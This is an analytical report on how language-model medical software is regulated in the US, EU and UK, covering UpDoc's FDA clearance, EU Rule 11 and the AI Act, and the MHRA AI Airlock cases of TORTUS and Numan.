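The FDA accepted that the two devices have the same intended use, since both give adults with type 2 diabetes their next insulin dose under a clinician's prescription. A substantially equivalent device may use different technology if the difference does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the company's data show the device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

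FDA staff had written in 2024 that generative AI would probably raise different questions even where the intended use was the same. UpDoc's application described the conversation as a method of "data entry". On that description, a spoken reading raises the same question as a typed one, which is whether the right number reaches the calculator. Innolitics thinks the narrow use and tight controls are the likely reason the FDA accepted a 510(k) instead of requiring De Novo classification.

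The description is open to challenge. A patient who mistypes a number on a keypad can usually see the mistake on the screen, and the software doesn't have to work out whether a word like "wobbly" describes a symptom. A language model's errors may depend on the patient's accent or choice of words, or on an update by the model's supplier. Those look like different questions of safety, and if the FDA had agreed, UpDoc would have needed the De Novo route.

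The choice of route also affects later products. The special controls in a De Novo decision could have included a test of the conversational component. The FDA instead placed UpDoc with other drug dose calculators, under a regulation titled "Predictive pulmonary-function value calculator". Innolitics notes that this regulation has no detailed list of special controls. Another company can now cite UpDoc as a predicate, and no published standard specifies how accurately a language model must record what patients say.

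### What the company had to show

UpDoc tested the software, its cybersecurity and its usability for the application, but performed no clinical testing. The FDA expected the software documentation to meet the requirements for a "major level of concern", because a wrong insulin dose can seriously harm a patient. In the usability studies, clinicians and patients with varying experience of technology carried out the critical tasks. The agency concluded that they could do so without use errors that might compromise safety.

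Neither public document gives the number of participants or errors. The only numerical pass marks are for future changes, some of which the company may make without a new review under a change control plan. The updated software must pass every automated test, and data imported from another source must exactly match values entered by hand. There is no published figure for how often the agent misrecords a spoken reading or misses a symptom. The documents also don't name the language model or its version. Innolitics cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc was using several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM.

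The company may have given the FDA more than this. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA's public list, warns that the published summaries leave out most of what an application may contain. The agency describes the software tests as "comprehensive testing across anticipated use scenarios", which could include thousands of recorded conversations or very few. A hospital would have to ask the company for the error rate.

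Some clinical evidence comes from outside the application. UpDoc's founders ran a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant at Stanford between March 2021 and December 2022. Digital Health Insights reports that, compared with patients on standard care, those using the assistant reached their best insulin dose sooner, took their insulin more consistently, had better blood glucose control and felt less distress about their diabetes. The trial supports the general idea of adjusting insulin through conversation, but it ended before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it can't show how accurately a product built on such models records what patients tell it.

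Muoio, in *Hygieia's cloud-based insulin titration app wins 510(k) clearance*, reported a randomised study of the predicate, d-Nav, in 181 patients, published in the *Lancet*. Hygieia's service also included a small team of health professionals, and d-Nav had no conversational agent. The trial is therefore better evidence for automated dose adjustment than for anything UpDoc added.

The FDA commonly clears AI devices without clinical testing. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, reports that only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

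### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device

Official sources do not count UpDoc as a generative AI device. On 10 June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any such device. The company had not yet announced the clearance, and the FDA's documents did not mention a language model, which could explain that statement. Timing cannot explain why the health department told MedTech Dive in September that there had still been no such authorisation, in an article that also quoted UpDoc's chief executive on FDA policy.

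The most likely explanation is the definition of "GenAI-enabled device". The FDA's 2024 discussion paper used the term for a device in which generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". UpDoc's most important output is a dose, which fixed software calculates, and a patient can enter all the data by keypad. On that reading, the language model is an optional way to enter data, and the department's statement is correct. But the definition also includes functionality, and the conversation is central to the company's product. The definition was for discussion only and does not settle whether UpDoc is a GenAI-enabled device.

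Record-keeping may also have contributed. The FDA compiles its list of AI devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms, and UpDoc's contain none. The agency has said it will explore ways to tag devices that contain language models, and has encouraged companies to disclose them. Until companies do, other cleared products could contain a language model without anyone outside the company and the FDA knowing.

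UpDoc is therefore the only device known to have been cleared with a language model in it, and no known cleared device uses one to produce the medical output. No further authorisation appears to have followed by early December 2026. In November, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency was still planning its policy and had received hundreds of comments.

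### Breakthrough designations and a pilot without authorisation

Several other generative products have an FDA breakthrough designation, which is easy to confuse with clearance. RecovryAI received one for a patient-facing application in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The designation is for devices that might treat or diagnose a serious condition more effectively than existing options. It gives the company more contact with FDA staff during development and priority review once it applies. The company still has to submit its evidence and obtain clearance, De Novo classification or approval, and the FDA may refuse.

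MedTech Dive lists other designations, including separate tools from Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft reports. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from late November, describes another tool that drafts radiology reports. These products give the model a much larger role than UpDoc does, because their drafts contain medical findings.

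The FDA's pilot programme TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) lets a few companies reach patients without authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

### Which functions could follow the same route

A 510(k) was possible for UpDoc, despite the risks of adjusting insulin, because its function had clear limits and an older device already performed it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA placed advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on a proposed scale of risk in a discussion paper of August 2026. UpDoc's model has to extract a short list of facts, and a tester can check each one against what the patient said. Innolitics expects the same approach to suit other dose calculators and tools that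 apply a fixed treatment protocol.

The imaginary hospital's language model produces the emergency ranking itself, but the system could perhaps be rebuilt in this way. The model would extract the patient's age, pulse and main complaint from the nurse's note, and fixed software would apply a published triage scale. Notes that the scale didn't cover would go to a nurse. The supplier would still need a suitable predicate, and the model could still miss "chest pain" in a note and leave the patient in the waiting room.

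The list of possible diagnoses is much harder to restrict. A doctor can enter any combination of findings, and the model can name any disease. Fixed software could check the list's format, but it could not determine the right diagnoses without performing the same task as the model. If the list fell outside the decision-support exemption, the supplier would have to find a cleared device with the same open-ended purpose. Without one, the supplier would need De Novo classification or premarket approval, and would first have to define the intended use narrowly enough for the FDA to assign a risk class.

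## European certificates for language-model tools and the changing law

A company seeking US clearance for a tool that lists possible diagnoses would struggle to find a predicate, which the European Union does not require. A German company, Prof. Valmed, already holds a European certificate for a language-model assistant that helps doctors choose diagnoses and treatments. A bill now before the European Parliament would rewrite Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which sets the risk class of most medical software.

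### Rule 11

The rule has three parts:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
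- All other software is in class I.

The part on decisions matters most for language models. Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* explains that the official guidance treats the part on monitoring as a special rule for software that only monitors.

Read literally, the part on decisions classifies software by the worst harm a decision may cause, however unlikely. A missed diagnosis can kill in almost any branch of medicine, so a strict reader could put most diagnostic software in class III, alongside artificial heart valves.

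Companies and notified bodies usually rely on a milder reading of Rule 11 in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which interprets the rule using the two factors of the IMDRF matrix. The group represents all the member states and a Commission official chairs it, but its guidance is not legally binding.

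| Role of the information | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | IIa | IIa | IIa |
| Drives management | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Serves to treat or diagnose | IIa | IIb | III |

The IMDRF put software that only informs decisions about minor conditions in its lowest category. The EU table has no class I, because Rule 11 puts any software used to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Little medical software is left in class I. One example in the 2019 edition of the guidance was an app that calculates a user's fertile days to help with conception.

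The examples do not always follow the table. The 2019 edition put software that ranks chemotherapy options for patients with a particular gene mutation in class IIa, although the wrong drug could be fatal. It put an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and informs a doctor in class IIb. The international forum had rated a similar heart program as driving management in a serious situation, which would be class IIa in the table. Two manufacturers could therefore assign comparable products to different classes in good faith, and a notified body might disagree with either.

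When more than one rule covers a product, the strictest applies. RAPS quotes an example from the guidance in which software shares the class of the device it works with but also has a purpose such as cancer diagnosis, which puts the whole product in class III. Likewise, if a supplier declared many medical purposes for one language model, the purpose with the highest class would determine the class of the whole product.

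### The four tasks under EU law

A maker must decide whether its tool is a medical device before classifying it. Under the guidance, software that only stores, archives or transmits data, or runs simple searches, is not a device. A language model that rewrites or condenses notes does more than this, but it counts as a device only if it has a medical purpose that concerns individual patients. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's explainer, stresses that the decision depends far more on the maker's claims than on the technology.

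The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for decision support whose basis a clinician can review. A clinician's check can reduce the risk, but it does not exempt the software from device law. The four tasks therefore have a different regulatory status than in the US, again assuming that someone has declared a purpose for each.

| Task | Medical device? | Likely class | Likely result in the US |
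|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting discharge letters | Probably not | None, or IIa if the draft adds conclusions | Not a device |
| Summarising records | Probably, if the summary is for treatment decisions | IIa | Probably not a device |
| Listing possible diagnoses | Yes | IIb | Unclear |
| Ranking emergency patients | Yes | IIb or III | Device |

The purpose of the discharge letter is to document what the ward's doctors have already decided, and a junior doctor corrects it. If the model adds "likely heart failure, consider a diuretic", the letter contains new information for a treatment decision, and the function would be class IIa or higher.

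The two legal systems differ most on the summary. The consultant reads it to decide what to do next for the patient, so it provides information for a decision in the ordinary sense of Rule 11. It only informs that decision, which keeps it in class IIa even for very ill patients. A supplier could try to avoid the rule by describing the summary as a reading aid with no role in treatment, but this would be hard to maintain if the sales material showed consultants using it to adjust medicines.

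The list of possible diagnoses helps a doctor reach a diagnosis, so it drives clinical management. The situation can be critical, because a doctor can enter any symptoms, including those of a heart attack or meningitis. Together, these two factors put the tool in class IIb. It would be in class III if the manufacturer declared that the model itself makes the diagnosis.

The emergency ranking also concerns critical situations. The international forum counted triage as driving management, which again leads to class IIb. But the hospital's staff normally call patients in the model's order, so a notified body might conclude that the ranking determines immediate care and belongs in class III. A rough precedent for class IIb is a platform from the company Infermedica that assesses symptoms and routes patients to appropriate care. It had a class IIb certificate, according to an announcement republished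 by RCN Worldwide Media (2025). The announcement contrasts the platform with general-purpose AI tools and does not indicate that the platform uses a language model.

A notified body must review any product above class I before sale. A hospital that repurposes a general-purpose model may have to take on the manufacturer's duties.

### How Prof. Valmed was certified

Prof. Valmed is a chatbot for health professionals, made by a company of the same name. In April 2025, the German technology association VDE announced in a press release, *Medical co-pilot*, that the product was the first AI-supported tool for clinical decision support with a class IIb certificate. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* confirmed the class and noted that class IIb also includes ventilators and infusion pumps.

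VDE is not a neutral source, because its consulting arm, VDE Health, advised the company on regulation, and the AI Quality & Testing Hub, which VDE founded with the state of Hesse, wrote the software. The account is still useful because it shows how a language-model product can get through a procedure designed for devices with fixed functions.

**Intended purpose.** The tool supports medical professionals in making diagnoses and selecting treatments. VDE mentions no particular disease or specialty. This purpose is much broader than the one cleared for UpDoc in the United States. It is close to that of the imaginary hospital's list of possible diagnoses, and one would expect class IIb under the guidance.

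A doctor types a question in ordinary language and receives an answer with references. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a database for relevant passages and the language model then writes an answer from them. According to VDE, the database contains validated specialist medical sources. If a doctor asked which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys, the system would look for the relevant guideline before the model wrote a reply. This limits the material behind the answer but not the questions a doctor can ask. The doctor can open the reference, but the search may miss the right passage, or the model may misstate a dose that the passage gives correctly.

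A manufacturer needs a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. It also compiles a technical file that describes the device, analyses its risks, reports the tests and explains how the device meets each applicable safety and performance requirement. VDE Health helped Prof. Valmed prepare both. The partners first planned the whole certification process, and they built the legal requirements into development from the start. VDE credits this approach for the product's very fast certification.

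**Clinical evaluation.** The file must include an evaluation of the clinical evidence for the declared purpose. Separate EU guidance divides this evaluation into three parts for software. In the blood thinner example, the manufacturer would show that the guideline is a sound basis for treating such patients, that the system reliably finds the passage and reproduces it correctly, and that the answers are clinically useful when the intended doctors ask about the intended patients. The law generally requires a new clinical investigation only for implants and class III devices, so the manufacturer of a class IIb device can often rely on published literature and its own tests.

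The last part is difficult because the tool's purpose is so broad. A test set of a few hundred questions could cover one specialty quite well, but spread across hundreds of diseases, it would contain only a handful of questions on each. The tool's average performance would then be a poor guide to its performance in a rare metabolic disorder, where a doctor may need the most help.

For class IIb devices, the notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical file of a representative product in each group of similar devices. If a company has only one product, that product is always examined. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark with the notified body's number. The notified body continues to audit the manufacturer at least once a year, and the manufacturer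 has its own surveillance duties.

An independent organisation has reviewed Prof. Valmed for a medical purpose, which is not true of general office assistants. However, outsiders can learn little about what the reviewers saw. VDE refers to "rigorous testing" and a special set of quality controls, but gives no error rate, number of test questions or clinical study, and does not name the notified body. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. The FDA's summary of UpDoc also lacks error rates, but does describe the product's inputs, limits and method of calculation. To find out how often Prof. Valmed recommends the wrong treatment, a hospital has to ask the company.

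### Later certificates

Prof. Valmed may have been the first language-model device anywhere to receive this kind of authorisation. Harvey (2025) made that claim in *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device* in July, five months before the FDA cleared UpDoc. Harvey's consultancy had hosted a webinar with the founders of Prof. Valmed's company. There is no official register of language-model devices to check the claim against.

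Another certificate went to a tool for medical coding, a less obviously medical function. Coding means assigning standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures in a patient's record, often for billing and statistics. Tandem Health announced in *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* that a notified body had reviewed its Coding Assistant and that it was now in class IIa. The company presents it as a clinical documentation product and describes it as only the second product based on a large language model to obtain a class II certificate.

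Many suppliers would call coding administrative work and stay outside device law. Tandem Health instead obtained a certificate for its coding function, and says it is building "regulated AI infrastructure for clinical workflows". Its motives may have been partly commercial, since a certificate distinguishes a product from uncertified competitors and could make it easier to add clinical functions later. A hospital cannot infer from one tool's certificate that every tool of the same kind needs one. Tandem's certificate covers only the coding function, so a hospital would have to check the status of any other Tandem product it uses.

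### High-risk AI under the AI Act

A device that contains a language model must also comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which dates from 2024. The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. For medical devices, this status depends largely on the class under device law. The Medical Device Coordination Group (2025) explains that an AI device is high-risk if it is a medical device itself, or a safety component, and a notified body has to assess it. The group's table gives these results:

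| Type of device | Notified body involved? | High-risk through device law? |
|---|---|---|
| Class I software without measuring functions | No | No |
| Class IIa, IIb or III | Yes | Yes |
| Made and used within one health institution | No | No |

The high-risk rules therefore target products like Prof. Valmed and Tandem's Coding Assistant. The maker must manage risks throughout the product's life, use relevant and sufficiently representative data, keep automatic logs, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. It must also design the system so that people can supervise it effectively. On this point the Act specifically mentions automation bias, which also led the FDA to exclude urgent decisions from its exemption. The hospital must follow the instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

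Some of the AI Act's requirements overlap with device law, which already requires risk management and testing. The Act adds requirements for logs and for oversight by the hospital. If a consultant complained that a record summary had omitted an allergy, the log could help the manufacturer establish whether the allergy was in the model's input. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for a medical task and does not require a trial in patients. The notified body would check the AI requirements in the same procedure as the device requirements.

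The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, kept these devices under both the Act and device law but postponed the high-risk duties for them to 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Products already on sale by that date generally need to comply only after a significant change in their design. For now, a hospital that buys a certified language-model tool is protected by device law but not by the high-risk part of the AI Act.

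### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The companies that build the underlying models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Every maker of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. There are exceptions for some open-source models.

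The Act places further duties on makers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point (arithmetic) operations. The maker must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

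The general-purpose duties do not amount to a clinical assessment, because a model's maker could fulfil all of them without testing the model on a single patient record. A clinical assessment starts from an intended purpose, with specified patients, users and conditions, whereas the Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. A model might resist every attempt to extract instructions for making a pathogen and still leave penicillin allergies out of record summaries.

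The duties can still help a device manufacturer indirectly. The manufacturer can learn something about the model's training and limits from the documentation, and a notified body can ask how the manufacturer has dealt with those limits. How much this helps will depend on the detail provided. For instance, a public statement that training data included "medical websites" would not show whether the model had learned from a dosing guideline that has since been withdrawn.

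### The proposed new Rule 11

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision of EU device law. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) draws on an evaluation that found that the current rules benefit patients, but at high and often disproportionate cost. The Commission argues that several requirements are stricter than the devices' risks justify and may lead manufacturers, especially small ones, to withdraw products or delay their launch. About 90 per cent of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized. Parliament and a group of member states including France and Germany had asked for reform in 2024.

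The changes to the software rules come from this general effort to reduce burdens. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* that speakers at a conference said the revision would clarify how manufacturers should classify software. The two versions of Rule 11 compare in outline as follows.

| | Rule 11 in force | Proposed Rule 11 |
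|---|---|---|
| Starting point for software used in diagnosis or treatment | Class IIa | Class I |
| What raises the class | The harm that a decision based on the information may cause | The seriousness of the patient's disease or situation |
| Who checks software at the starting point | A notified body | The manufacturer |

The new starting point is the most important change and would bring the EU closer to the IMDRF scheme. The test for a higher class would also become easier to apply in some cases. Under the current wording, a manufacturer has to imagine what a wrong decision could lead to, which is harder than saying whether a product is for patients with suspected strokes or people with mild hay fever.

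A general-purpose model doesn't fit this test well, because the situation depends on what the user types. The hospital's list of possible diagnoses and its emergency ranking would probably both stay above class I, since their users may be dealing with life-threatening illness. The record summary's class is less certain. A supplier could declare that it is intended for routine appointments with stable patients and argue for class I, even though a consultant might open the same summary when one of those patients arrived in crisis.

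In a position paper, the German medical research network TMF (2026) and other bodies call for Rule 11 to take still more account of how and where people use the software. They also ask for separate regulatory routes for rare diseases, children and other small patient groups. Without these routes, they argue, products disappear because evidence and certification cost too much, rather than because they are unsafe. Classifying a language model by its context of use would be more accurate than relying on a general description, but someone would have to find out how staff really use the tool, which the manufacturer may not know before sale.

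### What software would lose in class I

Under the law in force, a manufacturer whose product moves from class IIa to class I no longer needs a notified body. The product would normally also lose its high-risk status under the AI Act, because that status depends on the notified body's involvement. One change in an annex to the device regulation could therefore remove both the outside review and the AI Act's duties on data, logs and human oversight.

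If a company sold the record-summary tool as a class IIa device for routine clinics, a notified body would review the company's quality system and could select the technical file for examination. From August 2028, it would also check whether the company's data were representative and whether a consultant could supervise the tool in practice. If the tool were in class I, the company would assess itself. If it had tested the summaries only on short, tidy records, outsiders would probably not notice before hospitals started using the tool on files of several hundred pages.

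As a class I manufacturer, the company would still have to prepare a technical file and a clinical evaluation, run a quality system, report serious incidents and collect evidence after sale. National authorities can demand the file and take an unsafe product off the market. But they typically become involved after something has gone wrong, and an omission from a summary might go unreported.

The AI Act also has a second list of high-risk uses, independent of device law, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients. One of the hospital's four tasks, the emergency ranking, would therefore remain high-risk even if a manufacturer somehow justified putting it in class I. The list has no general entry for diagnosis or treatment, so it would not cover the record summary.

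One argument for class I, the lower class, is that it might persuade more suppliers to declare the medical purpose for which hospitals already use their products. The expense of a notified body gives suppliers a reason to avoid medical claims, and a product without a medical purpose has no clinical evaluation. If more suppliers declared that purpose, more tools would have a technical file that an authority could inspect. Class I would increase oversight of documentation tools now outside device law, but reduce it for tools that a notified body would otherwise have reviewed. Nobody has published an estimate of how many language-model products fall into each group.

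### The dispute over devices and the AI Act

The Commission's bill would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, and this part has caused more public argument than Rule 11. The Act's high-risk duties now apply directly to medical devices. Under Section B, those duties would apply to manufacturers only through device law, once the Commission had written them into further rules. The change would affect every class of device, including tools like Prof. Valmed.

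Parliament also considered such a move in the negotiations on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) describes compromise amendments from the internal market and civil liberties committees that would have deleted Section A and transferred medical devices to Section B. The campaign group warned that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". The final amendment left devices in Section A, but the Commission's bill was still under negotiation and could yet move them.

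Industry supports handling the duties within device law. *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), from MedTech Europe, the European trade association for medical technology, fully endorses the Commission's aim of streamlining the system. The association's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that Parliament had kept the requirements on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data and logging intact, and had only proposed that specialised notified bodies check them during the existing conformity assessment. Having one assessor and one file is sensible, and a reviewer who knows medical devices can judge better than a general AI specialist whether a missing allergy matters. But the AI Act already allows a single procedure for both sets of rules, so a transfer to Section B is not needed to avoid a second assessment, although it could remove some duplicate requirements.

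The argument also depends on a notified body being involved. Class I software would not undergo conformity assessment by an outside body, so there would be no such assessment in which to check the AI requirements. Industry's reassurance about the transfer therefore does not apply to products that the same bill's new Rule 11 would release from review.

The Bundesärztekammer (2026), the German Medical Association, insisted in July that if the high-risk requirements leave the AI Act, device law must incorporate them in full. It objected to the Commission's wording, that future rules should take the requirements "into account", because this would also permit weaker ones. The association also wanted the bill to explicitly name human oversight and the duties of hospitals and other users. Its point about users is strong because device law mostly addresses manufacturers, so a requirement that the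 hospital assign trained staff to supervise a model could easily be lost in the transfer.

Testing companies have similar concerns. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September that medical devices could fall outside the AI Act almost unnoticed, as a side effect of the device reform. The association represents Germany's technical inspection companies, some of which are notified bodies and earn money from the reviews the bill would reduce. That interest is a reason to read its warnings with care, but its description of the legal effect agrees with the doctors', who have no such income at stake.

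### The bill in December 2026

Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reported that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal and added some changes.

The first reactions to the committee's text were divided. Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform*, a statement by a German industry association, welcomed improvements in the classification rules and in the relationship with the AI Act, and put the reform's potential savings at 3.3 billion euros a year. TÜV-Verband said that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety, and warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks. Both responses single out the AI Act, so the committee's text evidently still reduces how far the Act applies to medical devices.

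The committee's vote does not change the law. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament has equal say with the Council, which represents the member states' governments (European Parliament, 2025), so the two must agree on a single text before the reform can take effect. Until then, the current Rule 11 applies, and a company that declares its language model as an aid to diagnosis still needs a notified body.

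## TORTUS and Numan: when added functions change a product's purpose

The European reform would let more makers of medical software assess their own products. Some already do so in Great Britain, where device law still follows older EU directives that do not contain Rule 11. One is TORTUS AI, whose tool TORTUS listens to consultations and writes the clinician's notes. The company has declared it a class I device, so no approved body has reviewed it. By adding functions one at a time, the company could turn the note-taker into a tool that influences diagnosis. Numan, an online healthcare provider, has a similar difficulty with an AI health coach that it does not consider a medical device.

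Both companies took part in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A regulatory sandbox is a controlled setting in which a regulator and companies examine how existing rules apply to real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, received 51 applications and took on seven candidates. Taking part did not give a company a ruling on its product.

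On 5 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on intended purpose with people from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* records the participants' views and is not MHRA policy. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) contains the companies' own accounts, which are not MHRA policy either.

### From transcript to diagnosis

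TORTUS turns speech into text, and a language model then writes a structured note or referral letter. A clinician must review the draft before it enters the patient's record. According to the company's statement of purpose, the product generates clinical documentation and does not replace a professional's decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

Suppose a patient tells the doctor, "I'm out of breath on the stairs, and my ankles are swollen by the evening." A note-taking tool could do progressively more with that sentence:

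1. **Transcribe.** The tool types the patient's words.
2. **Summarise.** It writes "breathless on exertion, ankle swelling in evenings" and leaves out the stairs.
3. **Highlight.** It moves the two symptoms to the top of the note and marks them as important.
4. **Suggest a code.** It proposes a standard code for the record, which could stand for "breathlessness" or for "heart failure".
5. **Suggest a diagnosis.** It adds "likely heart failure".

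The workshop participants did not agree on where documentation ends and decision support begins. The MHRA partly answered this on 29 July 2026 in *Ambient voice technology enabled products*, its guidance on tools that record and process consultations. According to the guidance, as quoted in the trade publication HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a tool is not a device if its maker intends it solely for transcription, summarising clinical conversations, drafting letters or suggesting codes for a clinician to review. Health Business' *MHRA publishes guidance on ambient voice technology* adds that a tool is a device if it is meant to support diagnosis, treatment or prevention. A tool that acts by itself, for instance by placing orders without a clinician's review, is also a device.

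On those terms, device law covers the suggestion "likely heart failure" but not the transcript or the summary. Neither list mentions highlighting. If the tool only sorts symptoms under standard headings, it is organising the note. But if it picks out these two symptoms because together they suggest heart disease, it is doing part of the doctor's reasoning, and decision support has arguably begun before the tool names any disease. The introduction to the MHRA case studies supports this reading, since it treats "clinically meaningful" prioritisation as a possible sign of an extended purpose when the maker has designed the tool to do it.

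Codes are harder to classify than the guidance suggests. A code for breathlessness records what the patient said, but a code for heart failure is a diagnosis if the doctor has not mentioned the condition. TORTUS AI makes a similar distinction. Its product currently offers "observational" coding, and the company lists diagnostic coding as a possible future function. Tandem Health's coding assistant has a class IIa certificate in the EU, whereas a British supplier can apparently offer code suggestions for review without any device assessment.

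The company could also add treatment recommendations from guidelines, summaries of the whole medical record, and actions in the record system, such as ordering tests. The July guidance exempts summaries of conversations, but that does not settle whether the imaginary hospital's one-page summary of several hundred pages is exempt. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort*, adding decision support could move TORTUS from class I to class IIa, where an approved body would have to assess it.

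### Whether errors can change the purpose

TORTUS AI also tested whether its product could drift from its purpose without anyone adding a function. The company split each note into short passages and looked for those that neither the conversation nor the clinician's typed remarks supported. It then used another language model, GPT-5.2, to judge whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. The company counted a note as having "drifted" if GPT-5.2 identified at least one such passage.

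One flagged note recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, although nothing in the consultation supported this. A doctor who later read the note might be less likely to consider an occupational lung disease.

The company tested two safeguards. The first, called the Shell, compares the draft with the conversation and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The second, the Context Guardrail, screens what the clinician types into a free-text box. A clinician could easily change what the tool does by using this box to request the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. The company included such requests in its simulated consultations.

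| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

In real consultations, only the Shell had a statistically significant effect. The company says this is because clinicians rarely try to use the tool beyond its purpose.

These figures need some care because the company tested its own product, did not measure omissions, and relied on an AI judge for the decisive assessment. The MHRA programme report concluded from another case study that such a judge is not enough on its own. The question about "any other" effect on decisions is also very broad. With both safeguards on, the judge linked only 0.3 per cent of the simulated notes to a changed diagnosis and 1 per cent to a changed prescription.

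TORTUS AI concluded that drift could move a product into the "functional territory" of class IIa. That seems to confuse an error with a purpose, since the company itself notes that UK classification depends on the intended purpose rather than on failures or misuse. A typist who misheard the patient could also have written the sentence about asbestos, but that would not mean the typist had started to offer diagnoses. The results are better read as evidence about safety. Even with safeguards, about one real note in five contained an unsupported statement that might matter clinically, which a hospital would want to know before buying.

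### Numan's health coach and blood tests

Numan sells a weight-loss programme that combines medication, clinicians and an app. The app includes Nu, a chatbot that gives advice on diet, exercise and habits. Numan positions Nu as a wellness product and states that it is not for diagnosis or treatment. For the workshop, the company described four versions of Nu:

- a coach that gives general lifestyle advice
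- a coach that also uses the person's diet, sleep, activity or weight
- a coach that responds to the person's blood test results after a clinician has reviewed them
- a coach that combines those results with a memory of past conversations and trends

Participants found the first version easiest to accept as a wellness product and were much less comfortable with the third. They discussed iron at some length. Giving a general explanation of what an iron test measures is education. Telling a user that their iron is low is closer to interpretation, and telling them that they have iron deficiency is naming a condition. If Nu then recommends supplements, it is also giving treatment advice.

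Interpreting a patient's own results can amount to diagnosis or monitoring, so the coach may acquire a medical purpose even if it is still labelled "wellbeing". The user is also a patient at home who may act on the answer without asking anyone. The MHRA report explains that for lay users, an indicative diagnosis may be enough for a product to count as allowing "direct diagnosis", a term in the classification rules. Participants thought current guidance left the term unclear for language models, and could not say whether it would apply to only one of the statements "you are anaemic" and "you have low iron".

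Personalised advice also carries a clinical risk. Some diseases change what is normal for a patient, so a chatbot that sees the blood result without the full history can get that advice wrong. The patient representative still argued strongly for tailored explanations, which are more useful than a leaflet.

The fourth version raises a different difficulty, because a chatbot that remembers someone's iron levels over a year to personalise its advice holds the same data as one that monitors a deficiency. Numan could add blood results, memory and condition-specific advice in separate updates, each with a modest risk, and end up with a product that participants regarded as a device. The MHRA programme report recommends periodic reviews of how features work together, because reviewing each addition alone could miss this change.

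All of this discussion was about a plan. Technical problems prevented a live demonstration of Numan's prototype, and nobody assessed whether its answers were correct.

### Tests for a medical purpose

The participants proposed several signs that a product has a medical purpose.

In a product's purpose statement, verbs such as "diagnose", "assess", "screen", "estimate" and "reduce" tend to imply a medical purpose, as do nouns such as "disorder" and "syndrome". Participants accepted that single words prove little. For example, a coach might help someone reduce snacking, and a supplier can easily replace "assess" with "explore". When Numan presented purpose statements with different verbs, the group found examples of the product's output more useful.

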